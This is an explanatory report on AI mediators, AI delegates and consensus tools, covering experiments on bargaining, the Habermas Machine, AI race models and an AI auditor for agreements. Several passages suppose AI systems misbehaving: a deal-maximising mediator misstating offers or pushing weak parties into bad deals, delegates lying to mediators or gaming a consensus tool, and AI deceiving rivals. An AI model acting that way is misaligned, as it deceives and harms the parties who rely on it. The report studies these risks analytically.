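Weak players were much more honest with the computer, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more common, and its rate fell far short of 87.5%. Many weak players still did not admit their weakness, so too often both players in a pair seemed strong, and the computer quit too often. Strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

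These rejections were reasonable. Under the rule, a strong player expects to do equally well by accepting a 50–50 proposal or going to war. If some weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. A small amount of lying can therefore make the arrangement fail. The players had little reason to improve, because each lost little from their own mistakes, even though those mistakes caused many wars. The computer also failed to bring more peace for the other half of the players, for whom strong opponents were rarer and the best rule concealed nothing, so concealment was not the only difficulty.

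AI delegates might calculate better than students, but that would not solve the problem, because a delegate that does equally well by lying or telling the truth has no incentive to be honest. A practical rule would have to make honesty clearly better for each side, even though this would make peace somewhat less likely.

### Finding trades between AI agents

Hörner and colleagues' mediator divides a single prize. In a dispute with several issues, a mediator could also find trades that increase the total value to be shared. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how much AI agents should know about each other when they look for such trades. Two copies of the same model each had plenty of the good the other preferred and a single unit of the good it preferred itself. With the least information, an agent knew only its own values. With coarse information, it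 also knew which good the other preferred, and with full information it knew the other's exact values.

Knowing the other side's exact values can lead to a deal with a smaller total gain. Suppose agent A has three units of good X and one of good Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. Each unit of X is worth 5 to A and 55 to B, and each unit of Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300. If B knows only that A prefers Y, this swap looks acceptable. If B knows how much A values Y, it can offer a single Y for all three X. A gains 80, so it may accept, and B gains 120, but the total falls to 200.

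Erdogan and colleagues compared direct talks with mediation in 30 markets where the second agent stood to gain most from offers like B's. In direct talks, the two agents exchanged up to eight messages, each seeking its own gain. In mediation, a third copy of the model tried to maximise the total gain and proposed a trade, which each agent accepted or rejected in private. They ran the comparison with four models.

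In direct talks, all four models achieved larger total gains with coarse information than with full information. The mediator did best with full information, coming close to the largest possible gain. When information was minimal or coarse, direct talks did better than the mediator. The agents could learn from each other as they talked, while the mediator had to base its proposal on what it was given. A mediator that questioned each side first might do better, but Erdogan and colleagues did not test one.

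Their other experiments suggest that a mediator could be most useful in complicated deals. When three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price in an auction, full information cut the gains of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 95% to 64% of the maximum, because the sellers asked for more and the buyers offered less. But it raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains in the two-good trades from 72% to 86%. With ten goods to trade, it helped nine of the ten models, because the agents needed the detail to find good packages. Complicated deals therefore need information that self-interested agents can misuse. A mediator that receives this information in confidence could use it to find trades without revealing it to the other side. However, the comparison with a mediator covered only two-good trades.

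These results support giving each side its own advocate and letting both sides confide in a mediator, as Forethought proposes. The mediator would have enough information to find a good deal, and each advocate would have only what it needs to judge an offer. But the experiment changed the mediator's goal, its instructions and the form of the talks as well as who had the information, so the change in information may not explain all of the gain. The experiment also gave the mediator the agents' true values, whereas a real mediator would have to rely on what loyal delegates chose to report.

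A false report could easily spoil the result. Suppose B's delegate tells the mediator that each unit of Y is worth 100 to B instead of 45. Moving Y to A now seems wasteful, so the mediator proposes only as much as A needs to agree, which is one Y for three X. B gains 120 instead of 30, and the total falls from 300 to 200, just as it did when B exploited A directly. Even without lying, B's delegate might prefer direct talks to a mediator that finds the largest total and leaves B a tenth of it. A mediator that could add payments to even out the gains would be more attractive to B, but because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, it could not always remove the motive to lie without losing some good deals.

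### AI and human mediators in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a mediator with people who had reason to be angry. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by the AI model GPT-4o. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. The buyer and seller had each posted a bad review of the other. They negotiated over the refund, the reviews and any apologies, and either could walk away.

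Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues by importance, and a better result on those terms earned the seller a larger bonus. The buyer cared most about the refund. A seller who cared most about the buyer's review could therefore offer a refund in exchange for removing the review, while a seller who mainly wanted to avoid a refund had less to trade.

Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator, and 55 had an AI mediator that ran on two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human mediators were novices from the same recruitment site as the sellers. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side valued and step in after any message.

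| Measure | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended in impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Share of openings that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | Not applicable |
| Seller's negative emotion around each intervention, from 0 to 1 | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |

For disputes without a mediator, Hale and Gratch measured emotion around the points where the AI would have stepped in. The AI's messages also raised sellers' positive emotion from 0.09 to 0.14. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, produced these scores by rating the text. Its ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings of anger and compassion but hardly at all with their ratings of fear and sadness, which also count towards the negative score. The evidence that the AI calmed people is therefore only moderately strong.

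The AI and human mediators differed more clearly in how they handled trade-offs. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises, while the AI suggested specific packages, such as a short apology from the buyer in return for a store credit and the removal of the seller's review. Joint gains with the AI, relative to those with a human mediator, were larger in disputes that offered more scope for trades. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance, as a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the same pattern in the sellers' own gains was significant. Hale and Gratch compared the AI's gains only with those of human mediators, so they did not show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator.

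The differences in the impasse rate could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI rescued disputes that would otherwise have failed. Professional mediators might also suggest trades as often as the AI did, and two human disputants might behave differently from a person facing GPT-4o. The sellers' priorities also shifted. When Hale and Gratch asked for them again afterwards, the answers only moderately matched the original ones. A mediator that relies on what people wanted at the start may therefore propose a deal that no longer suits them.

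Software mediators are older than language models. In the early 2000s, researchers built a web-based tool that showed negotiators whether they were moving towards agreement, identified likely causes of trouble and gave advice based on earlier research. They tried it on people negotiating seven issues in a conflict modelled on the one between the United States and Iraq before the 2003 war. Hale and Gratch's mediator instead reads the whole conversation and drafts terms that fit it.

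A simulation suggests that language models are good at drafting terms. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used AI to play both the disputants and the mediator in 330 real civil disputes from China. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediation in 20 disputes. They preferred the AI mediator's first proposal in ten, the human's in two, and neither in eight. On the mediator's awareness of fairness, they preferred the human in five disputes and the AI in two. This sample is too small to show that AI mediators are less fair, but the results are a reason to judge a proposal's quality separately from its fairness.

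### Whose warning would the parties believe?

Mediators often warn one side that the other will fight unless it receives a concession. Kydd argues that such a warning may be worthless from a neutral mediator. In the earlier example, A can safely demand 65 from B or gamble on 80, and the gamble is better only if A thinks the chance that B's war costs are high is above 62.5%. Now suppose a mediator has its own information and thinks the chance is 90%. If it tells A the truth, A demands 80 and there is a 10% chance of war. If it claims that B is ready to fight and A believes it, A demands 65 and there is no war. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore always say that B is ready to fight. A knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

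A mediator that partly shares A's interests would want A to demand 80 if B were likely to give in, so A has reason to believe it when it advises settling for 65. The mediator has to care enough about A's share to accept some risk of war. But if it cares much more than A does, it will urge A to hold out when A would rather concede.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn its leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe him. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin met Slobodan Milosevic in Belgrade. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously,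 and he accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd thinks he believed them because Russia was on Serbia's side. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant, so the second case is weaker evidence than the first.

Kydd also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a side allied with the mediator tended to do worse. This fits the idea that biased mediators succeed by persuading their own friends to concede. But Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator that favours one side can't build trust between the two, and neither can one that only wants them to cooperate. In a single encounter, a mediator without a commitment to honesty can be believed only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate view of it and doesn't stand to lose too much from conflict.

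This suggests that a neutral AI mediator could search for terms, and each side's own AI adviser could then say whether to accept them. The advisers' loyalty would help the sides agree. If an adviser that wants the best result for A tells A to concede, A can't dismiss the advice as a trick to secure peace at its expense. But the adviser may know too little about B to judge whether A should concede. Kydd notes a similar problem with human mediators, since those closest to one side may have the least new information to offer about the other.

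### The neutrality problem

An AI mediator can favour neither party and still favour agreement over no agreement. The auction house earns most of its fees only when a car sells, and Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties settled. Training an AI mediator to maximise the number of deals would give it the same incentive. It might learn to misstate offers, as the employee did with the $3,600 price, or to push a weak party into a deal it should refuse. One lie may do no harm, but parties who learned of the practice would doubt everything the mediator told them. Developers could instead reward a mediator for withdrawing at the right time. Casella and colleagues paid their human mediators 60 for a proposal that both sides accepted, 40 for refusing to mediate and 20 for a proposal that a party rejected.

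Bias towards one party is harder to detect in a language model than in a simple program. Casella and colleagues could show their computer's whole rule on a screen, but a language model has no short rule to show. Hale and Gratch warn that such models can absorb human biases from their training text and may favour Western views in cross-cultural disputes. The parties could run the same dispute through the mediator many times with their roles swapped, and check whether one position or nationality regularly got better terms. This would reveal a consistent bias, but not an operator's interference in one important negotiation.

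Confidentiality makes such interference hard to detect. A strong country that receives a 50–50 proposal isn't supposed to know how the mediator reached it, so it can't tell whether the mediator followed the rule or favoured its rival. Neither side can see what the mediator told the other. Access to the code would help only if they could also verify that nobody had changed it or read its inputs, and Forethought accepts that the security needed for high-stakes talks doesn't exist yet. Two companies could hire a firm independent of both to run the mediator, but two powerful governments may find no operator that both trust, and might have to build and run the system together.

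The parties may also mislead the mediator. Kydd argues that parties with a reason to bluff to each other have the same reason to bluff to a mediator who will pass the claim on. Hörner and colleagues' rule overcomes this in theory, but many weak players kept bluffing in the laboratory. Erdogan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the mediator true values, and Hale and Gratch avoided it by paying people according to the priorities they had stated. Neither experiment shows whether an AI mediator could find good trades using only what loyal delegates chose to tell it.

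A mediator could rely less on such claims if it checked some against evidence, such as accounts, delivery records or a surveyor's report on the boat, and kept the documents private. A supplier's costs would be easier to check this way than how much a government cares about a border. The mediator could also ask each side only to rank the issues, which reveals less than giving exact values, but Erdogan and colleagues' mediator did worse than direct talks when it had only rankings.

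## What do AI consensus tools do, and is it bargaining?

AI consensus tools search for wording that the members of a group will endorse, usually on a public question such as whether to lower the voting age. A mediator between rivals, by contrast, looks for terms that each side will accept in place of a fight or a lawsuit. Some designers think these tools could also help with contracts and diplomacy, but that depends on how much of a negotiation is a search for shared wording.

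### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known consensus tool is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built and tested at Google DeepMind. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Participants never talk to each other. Each communicates only with the system, as the parties to a dispute do when a mediator sees them in separate rooms. A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question:

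1. Each person writes a private opinion with reasons, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winning drafts, and the participants rank those themselves.
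5. Each person privately criticises the top statement. The system drafts and selects again with the criticisms included, and the participants rank the new versions. They then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose four of seven people prefer a compromise that lowers the voting age only for local elections, three prefer no change, and the model has drafted two nearly identical versions of the compromise. If each person voted for one favourite, the four might split two and two, and "no change" would win with three votes. In pairwise comparisons, each version of the compromise beats "no change" by four to three.

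Tessler and colleagues trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. A later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

### What the experiments found

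The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's. The AI's advantage over these amateur mediators was modest. Its larger practical advantage may be speed, since it took seconds and the humans took minutes.

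Participants preferred the statements revised in response to criticism to the originals in about two-thirds of rounds. To check whether people simply liked whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the final drafts came from a system that had not received the criticisms. People ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured division by subtracting the share of members on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not change in other groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other people's views doesn't explain the effect. An exploratory analysis found a similar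 convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's. The effect may therefore come more from the procedure, in which each person responds to a proposed common statement, than from the AI. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

A tool that seeks broad support could easily ignore the minority. To check this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale between "yes" and "no", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise in the first version. The majority's side still grew more often, in 29–32% of rounds, compared with 20–26% for the minority's.

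The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions, and division fell again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The results also had no practical effect, so participants could endorse a statement without facing its consequences.

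### Maps and slates

Pol.is, an older system, lets participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that win support across the groups, but it does not write a common statement. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers's critical essay on AI and democracy, describes the use of Pol.is in Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations. Suppose that one group wants strict rules for a new taxi app and another wants none, but both vote for compulsory insurance. Pol.is shows the two groups and puts the insurance statement at the top. Wichers objects that the more divisive statements then fade into the background. The system also works mainly from votes, so it loses much of the reasoning behind them.

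Another approach selects several statements that together represent the population. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write statements and a voting rule to choose among them. In its case study, the method condensed the written opinions of 100 people into five statements, each representing 20 people. The rule prevents a large group with a shared view from going unrepresented. If an omitted statement would satisfy any 20 people to a certain degree, at least one of them must already be represented by a statement that satisfies them that much.

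The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), addresses how much space each opinion receives. If 90 people favour a policy and 10 oppose it, a set with one statement for each side represents everyone, but a reader might conclude that opinion is evenly divided. The sequel therefore measures how much space each statement takes up, for example by its length, and requires an opinion's share of the space to match its share of the people. The 90 supporters' view would receive about nine-tenths of the space.

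A negotiator might learn more from a map of opinions or a representative set of statements than from one agreed statement, because both preserve the disagreement that a deal would have to settle. But neither method searches for a deal, and giving each group space in proportion to its size matters little between two rivals, since either can refuse terms regardless of how many people the other represents.

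### From small groups to AI representatives

The 2024 experiments used a model from 2022 and groups of at most five. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues consider how to include many more people. Current models can read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the resulting statement reflected them, and a statement meant for a thousand people to endorse might end up short and bland. They suggest, but have not tested, dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at each level.

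Larger groups still need people to read, write and vote. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website of the same name, which they built to give this work to AI representatives. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion for the user, proposes common statements and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings, and users can correct anything their agent has written. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when they analysed it.

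The agents often sounded alike. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who sit through one may differ from those who don't, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that agents were giving the model's usual answer in place of the user's own. Agents in Anthropic's book market similarly knew too little about the people they traded for.

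Users either rarely noticed misrepresentations or rarely acted on them. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues consider this a serious problem because revision is how users catch misrepresentation. A correction also changes only what the agent writes in future, so its earlier opinions on similar topics stay the same unless the user finds and edits each one.

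Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a common statement for ten discussions. Two AI models rated how well each statement matched the agents' opinions and how specific it was. They rated specificity from 1, for a bare principle, to 4, for a commitment that specifies who must do what.

| How the statement was produced | How often it matched an agent's opinion better than a plain AI summary (first judge, second judge) | How specific it was, from 1 to 5 (first judge, second judge) |
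|---|---|---|
| The agents' own proposals and rankings | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One AI, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

The statements the agents chose were the most representative of all ten, and also vague. Low and colleagues explain that once a statement spells out who must act, how and by when, some members will no longer endorse it. Being specific made statements much less representative according to one judge and slightly less according to the other, and neither judge was one of the people represented. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for rivals because their disputes are often about those details.

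### The case against aiming for consensus

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects to the goal of consensus itself, arguing that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a necessary result because a session that produces no common statement counts as a failure. Habermas wanted people to argue with openness to agreement, but he called actual consensus "unattainable" and held that every decision must stay open to challenge. Participants in the experiments wrote twice and evaluated twice, alone, and never answered each other's arguments. Palomo Hernández therefore thinks any change in their views came from text that an algorithm had chosen for its acceptability.

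He adds that the process hides political choices. A language model wrote the questions from examples the designers supplied, and the designers removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. Others had therefore decided what was open to debate before the participants arrived. This objection applies more to the experiments than to the tool, since a group could choose its own questions, as Palomo Hernández accepts.

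Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but doubts whether generated consensus is the right kind of agreement and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises a broader argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that treating technology as the cure for democracy's problems takes conflict out of politics and bypasses the organisations, such as parties and unions, through which people act together. Wichers makes the related argument that a party that loses a vote keeps its rights and can try again, while people whose views lose out inside an algorithm have no such standing. She also cites the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who fears that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe an AI is neutral.

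The designers reply that a common statement can record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives a later vote or negotiation its agenda. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they would have decided differently. Tessler and colleagues describe the statements as proposals that participants can criticise or reject, not as binding policy. They would use the tool as part of a larger process that includes careful selection of participants and expert evidence.

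This answers the charge that the tool cannot record disagreement, but it is less convincing about what the tool tends to produce. The system selects the drafts it predicts people will rank highest, so a draft that exposes an awkward conflict survives only if people are likely to rank it highly too. The 2024 experiments also counted growing agreement as a success. Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and that participants be able to trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge the clause. This design would suit negotiators too, but nobody has tried it yet.

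### Two rivals who agree and have no deal

Suppose the two companies in the race submit their opinions to a consensus tool. Each earns 3 if both slow down and 1 if both speed up. The tool proposes the statement "Both companies should slow down". Both sincerely endorse it, because each would rather earn 3 than 1.

Neither company has a reason to behave differently after the endorsement, because each still does better by speeding up. The endorsement is also weak evidence of what either company intends. Like the announcements in Fearon's game, it carries no penalty, so a company that planned to race would give it too.

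The statement also leaves open who bears the burden. If company A is ahead of company B, both could freeze their work at its present level, which preserves A's lead, or A could stop while B catches up.

| Outcome | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both speed up | 1 | 1 |
| Both freeze at the present level | 4 | 2 |
| A stops and B catches up | 2 | 4 |

Both arrangements are better for each company than the race, so a bargaining zone exists. Suppose the tool drafts one statement for the freeze, one for catching up and one that says only "slow down". A ranks them freeze, "slow down", catch up, and B ranks them in reverse. Every pair of drafts then ties one vote to one, so the Schulze method cannot choose between them. In a group of five, a majority would break the tie, but a vote cannot force a company to slow down. "Slow down" is the only draft that neither company strongly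 opposes, but it leaves open whether B gets to catch up.

The companies have to bargain to get a deal. A might pay B an amount worth 1 in return for a freeze, which would leave each with 3. But each gains by misstating what the arrangements are worth to it, so a confidential mediator that could propose payments would be more useful than a tool that only improves the wording. The companies would also need a way to check and enforce the agreement.

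A consensus tool is therefore not a bargaining tool by itself, but it can help rivals prepare to bargain. In this example, it would establish that both companies prefer slowing down to racing, which rivals sometimes doubt. It could also help a government or union that negotiates for thousands or millions of people learn which outcomes they would accept and why, so that it could give its negotiator better instructions. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that AI mediation could help several countries agree on the text of an international regulation, perhaps as a first phase that leaves the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods.

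Once the wording has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate the tool. The Habermas Machine assumes that participants report their opinions sincerely, and its designers don't know whether they would if the stakes were real. Asking people to rank drafts instead of scoring them limits exaggeration, because nobody can outweigh the others by giving a draft an extreme score. Ranking doesn't stop a party from submitting a false opinion or putting a fair compromise last. In the experiments, the minority's criticisms moved the final text towards its side by more than its numbers would justify. A loyal AI delegate that learned this would criticise every draft, even those its principal would gladly sign.

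## Could deals found by AI stop a race between states or AI companies?

Rivals in a race would all prefer that everyone slowed down, but they have failed to agree on terms for doing so. AI might find those terms, though a simple model of an AI race suggests that finding them can be the easy part of stopping the race.

### The race as a failed bargain

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions finishes first. A winner with precautions of 0.6 has a 60% chance of a successful AI and a 40% chance of a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on enmity,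 which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, so each values the other's success half as much as its own, and both know that the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill. In equilibrium the leader takes precautions of 0.6 and the follower 0.3, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and winning that way is worth no more to it than the 0.3 it expects from letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader took more precautions, the follower would gain by overtaking it.

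If both teams took full precautions, there would be no disaster and the leader would still win, with a payoff of 1 to the follower's 0.5. The teams don't need an AI to find this deal, but the follower has a reason to break it. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can cut its precautions to just under 0.7, finish first and expect a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its precautions too.

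The leader could remove the temptation by promising the follower slightly more than 0.2 out of its winnings. The follower would then expect more than 0.7 from letting the leader win, and the leader would keep nearly 0.8, which is still more than it expects from the race. But the leader would have to hand over the follower's share after it had won, when it would control a very powerful AI, so this is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology, and reducing the number of teams by merging them.

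Their most surprising result is about what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas. A team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters and the less skimping on precautions matters.

| Case | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
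|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum skill 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum skill 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum skill 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, a team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. Cutting its precautions by 0.02 raises that chance by only 0.01, and in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its victory more dangerous. The two effects cancel out, so it has no reason to cut. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and when two teams know they are close, a small cut can decide the race. It is usually safer for each team to know only its own skill than for everyone to know everything, but the reverse is true when enmity is low and skill matters little.

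The model leaves out a lot, since it assumes a single prize and teams that know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. AI companies can also no longer realistically stay ignorant of each other's strength, because they sell products that their rivals can test. The result still matters for negotiators, because rivals who prove their strength to each other in talks may race more dangerously if the talks fail. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build.

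### What diplomats use AI for now

Diplomats and their advisers already use AI, though on a more modest scale than in the proposals for AI delegates and mediators. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy and the head of Russia's Direct Investment Fund, said that AI helps prepare for negotiations. According to RBC-Ukraine's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, he said a negotiator can give a neural network the relevant data, ask it to draft an agreement, and then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more and argue for its concerns better. Glas Srpske's *Dmitrijev* (2026) reports that he also said people must always check the results.

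It isn't certain which talks he meant. RBC-Ukraine connects his remarks to the peace talks with Ukraine, while Glas Srpske refers to international negotiations in general. His role has also been unclear. In February, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that he described progress in the peace talks, but in April a Kremlin spokesman said he was "not engaged in negotiations on Ukraine", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Economic Envoy Arrives in United States for Talks* (2026).

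The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has built a tool that looks for terms all sides could accept. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, researchers used AI to help analyse peace plans published since January 2024 and drew 20 possible terms from them. Experts then scored how well each term serves the interests of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, from 0 to 10, and how willing each party is to compromise on it. A user assembles a draft, and the tool shows whether any party's satisfaction falls to the level at which it would probably walk away. If so, an optimiser highlights the terms most worth changing.

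The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* includes opposing terms, such as Ukraine joining NATO or giving up its ambition to join, and Russia's frozen assets going back to Russia or paying for rebuilding Ukraine. The tool can therefore help users find trades across issues, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it. It can't suggest terms that aren't on its list. Its walk-away levels are also outsiders' estimates, and governments have good reason to hide their real ones.

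The same information can help a negotiator get a larger share of a deal's benefits, because someone who knows Russia's walk-away level knows how little to offer. According to IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in *The Economist*, the project aims to support Western diplomats, draws on a database of 374 peace agreements and includes AI "advisers" modelled on historical leaders. In tests, some AI models favoured escalation more than others, so a government's choice of model could affect the advice it gets.

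Mediators are learning to use AI as well. *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (OKFN, 2026) describes an online course that the Open Knowledge Foundation ran with the Conflux Center in September 2026 for staff of governments, universities and organisations such as the United Nations and the African Union. Miloš Strugar, a co-founder of the center who advises the UN on mediation, argues that resolving conflicts takes "superior human intelligence". Of the three examples, this training has the clearest link to helping all sides, since mediators work for an agreement and not for one party. The adviser Dmitriev described could also help a settlement if it made clear which of Russia's concerns mattered most, but he described using it to move the terms towards Russia.

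### Do rivals lack a deal or the means to enforce one?

AI researchers disagree about the main obstacle to cooperation. Some think it is bargaining, meaning the difficulty of agreeing how to split the gains. They point to children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and wars. On this view, countries fight because they disagree about who would win, so AI that gave both sides the same reliable estimate would make war less likely.

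Others think people can usually find a deal but can't enforce it. Large companies lose a lot to shirking and infighting, and most employees would gladly agree that everyone should stop, but nobody could hold them to it. Universities reward published papers more than work on important problems, partly because papers are easy to count.

In one of their examples, country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and fighting would cost each a trillion dollars. If they could enforce agreements, they could avoid the cost of fighting by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. Without enforcement, A will attack whenever it loses the roll, so B's chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99%. B could surrender in return for compensation, but A could later take it back.

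AI might help with either obstacle. If AI delegates could inspect their own goals and show them to each other, they could apply a formal rule for dividing the gains. But AI may get better at deceiving rivals as quickly as it gets better at detecting deception.

In the example of the two teams, the only problem is enforcement, because both teams already know that full precautions would suit them. Real rivals also have to agree on who bears the burden of slowing down. An AI tool could help them find terms, but they would still have to trust each other to keep them.

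Politics can block a deal even when the means of enforcing it exist. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes a fictional race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have already worked on ways to enforce such agreements, but neither wants to look as if it is giving in. The leaders also doubt that the technology can guarantee the other side's honesty, although their engineers are more hopeful. In the end they do nothing. A mediator might help with the first problem, because neither side would be accepting its rival's proposal. The second requires monitoring that both leaders and engineers trust.

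### An auditor that reports only agreed conclusions

Monitoring can expose the secrets that a company's rival would most like to see, because the company may have to open its files to prove that it is keeping a promise. Forethought proposes using an AI auditor. The company and its rival hire the auditor together and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all the company's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both parties the same report, with its answers and its judgement of whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The auditor's operator then deletes the company's data.

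If two AI companies agreed on a set of safety tests, an auditor could report that a company had run every test without revealing how capable its models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be dangerous for rivals to know too much about each other, and this arrangement would reduce that danger. The companies would have to choose the auditor's questions carefully, because asking whether a model had passed a certain capability threshold could reveal who was ahead. Publishing the questions would also make it harder for companies to use the arrangement as cover for collusion.

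In the two-team example, the follower gets 0.5 if it keeps the agreement, almost 0.7 if it cheats successfully, and 0.3 if the auditor catches it and the race resumes. The auditor must therefore catch at least half of all attempts to remove the incentive to cheat. If enmity is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the follower gets only 0.1 by keeping the agreement and about 0.03 in the race, and the auditor must catch 90%. The rivals who most need an auditor therefore also need the most reliable one. Both detection rates assume that the auditor catches the follower before it wins the race.

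False alarms may be the harder problem. Suppose both companies are honest, and the auditor reports on each of them every month with a 5% chance of a false accusation in each report. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 71% chance of making at least one false accusation within a year. To bring that below 3%, the error rate per report would have to be about 0.1%. Rivals could tolerate some false alarms if the agreement required a second inspection before anyone resumed racing, but a company that really was cheating would gain time during that inspection.

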